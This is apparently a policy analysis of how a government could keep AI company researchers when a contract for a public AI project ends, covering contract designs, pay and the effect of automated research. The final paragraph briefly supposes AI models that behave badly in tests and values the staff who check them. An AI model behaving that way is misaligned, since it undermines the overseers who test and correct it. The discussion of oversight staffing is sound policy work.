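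On Monday, another AI coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and remaining staff of about 210. Cognition got 84 per cent of the workforce and Google 16 per cent, but Google had chosen the people it hired. It paid the equivalent of $60 million for each of them, although the payment also covered the licence and money for Windsurf's investors. A government that counted only how many staff carried over could overlook the loss of those it most needed.

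Cognition said that all of Windsurf's remaining employees would share in the proceeds and that their shares would vest earlier. About three weeks later, it laid off 30 of them and offered nine months' salary to any of the other 200 or so who chose to leave. The layoffs alone removed about 14 per cent of the staff Cognition had taken on. At Livermore, the first large job cuts came three months after the takeover.

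Windsurf's staff moved partly because their old employer had lost its leaders and its planned buyer. An AI company that lost a government contract would often be in a much better position. If it still had commercial customers, it could offer its researchers their old jobs and give notice only to people whose work depended on the contract.

### Proposals for a public AI project

Several writers expect AI companies to work for a government project as contractors, or recommend that they do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the companies' relationship with the US Department of Defense might resemble Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's. He also suggested a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government.

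Forecasters are less certain that such a project will exist. In *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their average was 34 per cent:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of AI companies or laboratories | 14% |
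| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during development | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The uncertainty range was wide, from 11 to 61 per cent. Participants favoured the consortium and the contractor partly because both would let the government draw on private-sector talent without much coercion. *Soft nationalization* argues, by contrast, that a single consolidated project is unlikely and that the government will gradually tighten its control over separate companies. In that case there would be no project contract to hand over, and the staff would stay at their current companies.

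The proposals that discuss staff mostly deal with how to attract them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would take part willingly only if they could profit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which incentives could persuade companies to join a central project. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would avoid relying on the companies. It proposes a federally funded research centre, the category that includes the DOE laboratories, and expects the centre to recruit from the same pools as industry. That is realistic for salaries, since the federal pay scale would not apply, but the centre would have no shares to offer.

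Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project contract that could pass from one company to another. A coalition led by the United States would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they built. Member countries would choose the company by a two-thirds vote. The draft treaty's one-sentence clause on hiring a company does not mention the company's staff, although the proposal notes that the best researchers might be reluctant to work for a government. The coalition could replace the company by another vote, but it might then have hardly anyone to improve the models it owned.

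Legal force would not solve this, because employees could still resign even if their company had to do the work. The Defense Production Act might let the US government compel a company to accept a contract, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, though experts dispute how far this power goes. But the act's power to put government orders first does not cover employment contracts.

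DOE already has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025. It connects the national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data. The Hamiltonian Journal argues that the programme lacks a way to bring in private companies, so it offers no model for moving their staff.

### A break between the government and Anthropic

In 2026, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its models. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The newsletter ExoBrain reported at the time that the president also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to switch, and that the legal basis was unsettled.

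This dispute was over a product, so it differs from ending a contract to run a project. It still shows what a government has left when it buys AI from a company and the relationship fails. Agencies had time to find another supplier but had no claim on Anthropic's models or researchers. The company kept its commercial business and went public later that year.

The agencies could turn to rival AI companies that have their own models and full staffs. DOE cannot do this at Los Alamos, because no company has thousands of spare people who know how to run the site. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for the government to keep a particular team, but it also means the government may not need to keep that team.

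### Three designs for a public project

Under a contract, the company's staff could work on company premises, at a government site, or in a subsidiary formed for the project. The table shows what would probably remain if the government ended the contract.

| Design | What could carry over | Which staff would probably move | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff on company premises | Models and records the contract gives to the government | Very few | Replacing the team |
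| Company staff at a government site | Computers, models, records and security systems | Those who value the project or its computers | Building or renting the site's computers |
| Subsidiary formed for the contract | All of the above if the government provides the site, plus the employer itself | Most, unless the parent company takes them back | Pay that replaces the parent's shares |

If 600 people worked on the project and each earned $2.4 million a year, as in the earlier example, matching their pay would cost $1.44 billion a year, of which only $240 million is salary. That is a huge payroll for 600 people, but it is about 6 per cent of the $22.4 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on computing in mid-2026, so a government that could afford the computers could also afford the staff. The limits on reimbursed pay would be a greater obstacle than the total cost.

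### Company staff on company premises

This design is the quickest to start, because the researchers keep their offices, computers and managers. It is also the weakest when the contract ends, because the 600 people could move to the company's commercial research without changing desks. A hiring preference would require the successor to offer them jobs but wouldn't give them a reason to accept.

The government's position would depend on what it had bought, which might be a finished model without the tools to change it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* advises DOE to let companies keep technology they owned before a project started, while the government benefits from the resulting models. This would make companies more willing to take part, but it could also leave a successor with a model that only the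 outgoing company's software can train further.

A sensible government would pay for thorough records, keep a tested copy of each model and have a second company ready to take over with its own people, rather than rely on AI staff carrying over. A second team of 600 would cost another $1.44 billion a year if it worked full time, but less if it only reviewed the first team's work and practised running the models.

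### Company staff at a government site

Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location, where they would face close monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". If the government also owned the computers there, the arrangement would meet the site condition. The researchers would still work for the AI company, as the Los Alamos staff worked for the university, but unlike the university, the company would have similar work to offer them elsewhere.

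Some AI researchers would stay for the computers. Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out. Anyone who wanted to work on the largest models would then have to do so at the site, much as a plutonium chemist has to work at Los Alamos. A project that spent three times as much on computing as Anthropic did in mid-2026 would pay about $67 billion a year, nearly twice what DOE committed to its 24 operating contracts in fiscal 2023.

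Secrecy would have mixed effects on retention. Experience with classified models would be less useful to a commercial employer, since researchers could not describe or reuse much of what they had learned. But security checks and monitoring could persuade people to return to the company as soon as the contract ended. If the company held a place open for each of them, the government would be paying for a site its best researchers could leave without having to look for another job.

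### A subsidiary formed for the contract

A subsidiary comes closest to DOE's usual arrangement. It would employ the 600 people, hold the project's leases and licences, and have no other business. The government could go further than DOE normally does by obtaining an option to transfer the whole subsidiary to a successor. The staff would then keep the same legal employer, so nobody would have to accept a new job offer.

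The main risk to workforce carryover at a frontier AI laboratory would be the parent company, which would have a similar laboratory nearby and could invite the best researchers back. At a DOE site, the owners of the outgoing company usually have no such laboratory nearby. An AI parent's promise not to rehire the researchers might be unenforceable, because California courts have refused to enforce some agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff.

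Shares in the parent would also discourage the subsidiary's staff from moving to the successor, because they would lose future awards if they left. Ending those awards would make staff easier to carry over but harder to recruit, since few would join the subsidiary without them.

The government might get round this by tying pay to the AI project, as DOE ties pensions to a site. For example, it could pay each of the 600 employees a $1 million bonus for every year they stayed, whichever company was in charge. This would cost $600 million a year, less than 3 per cent of the same $22.4 billion computing bill.

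The bonus would probably work best for recent hires, who have fewer shares and more to gain. It would mean little to someone with $100 million, who would stay or leave because of the work and the people in charge. The government would also have to fund it reliably. DOE can promise pensions decades ahead because it expects its sites to remain open, but nobody knows how long an AI project would last.

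The company would have to agree to the subsidiary at the start, and its staff might have little say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. Employees receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. Researchers who disliked the plan could probably object most effectively by resigning.

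### What automated research would change

If AI does most AI research, a project needs fewer people to get the same amount done. Under the forecasters' definition, a team with a tenfold system does in one week what it would otherwise do in ten. Suppose only 100 of the project's 600 staff carry over, but the successor keeps the model. Those 100 people could do as much research as 1,000 without such a system.

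If the outgoing company has a copy of the same model and the other 500 people, it can do the work of 5,000. The successor can do more research than the original team could before automation, but it has only a fifth of the outgoing company's capacity. Whether the loss of staff matters then depends on the government's aim. A staff of 100 may be enough for a capable public project, but if the government wants the most advanced project in the world, it could fall behind the outgoing company.

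The example assumes that research increases in proportion to the number of people. If computing power sets the limit instead, the extra 400 people would add less, and the organisation with more computers would lead. This would favour a government that owned a large site and weaken the case for spending billions to keep every researcher.

Automation would also make delays more damaging. DOE gives a successor four months to take over at Savannah River. If a project moves ten times as fast as an unaided team, four months without progress would lose as much research as that team does in 40 months. A slow handover of the models and computers could set a successor back more than losing many ordinary staff.

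The staff most worth keeping would be those who check what the AI systems do. Someone who has watched a model behave badly in earlier tests may recognise the problem when it returns, even if it was never well documented. An automated project might have only ten such people among 600. The government could afford to offer each of them far more than the average, but it would need to identify them before ending the contract.
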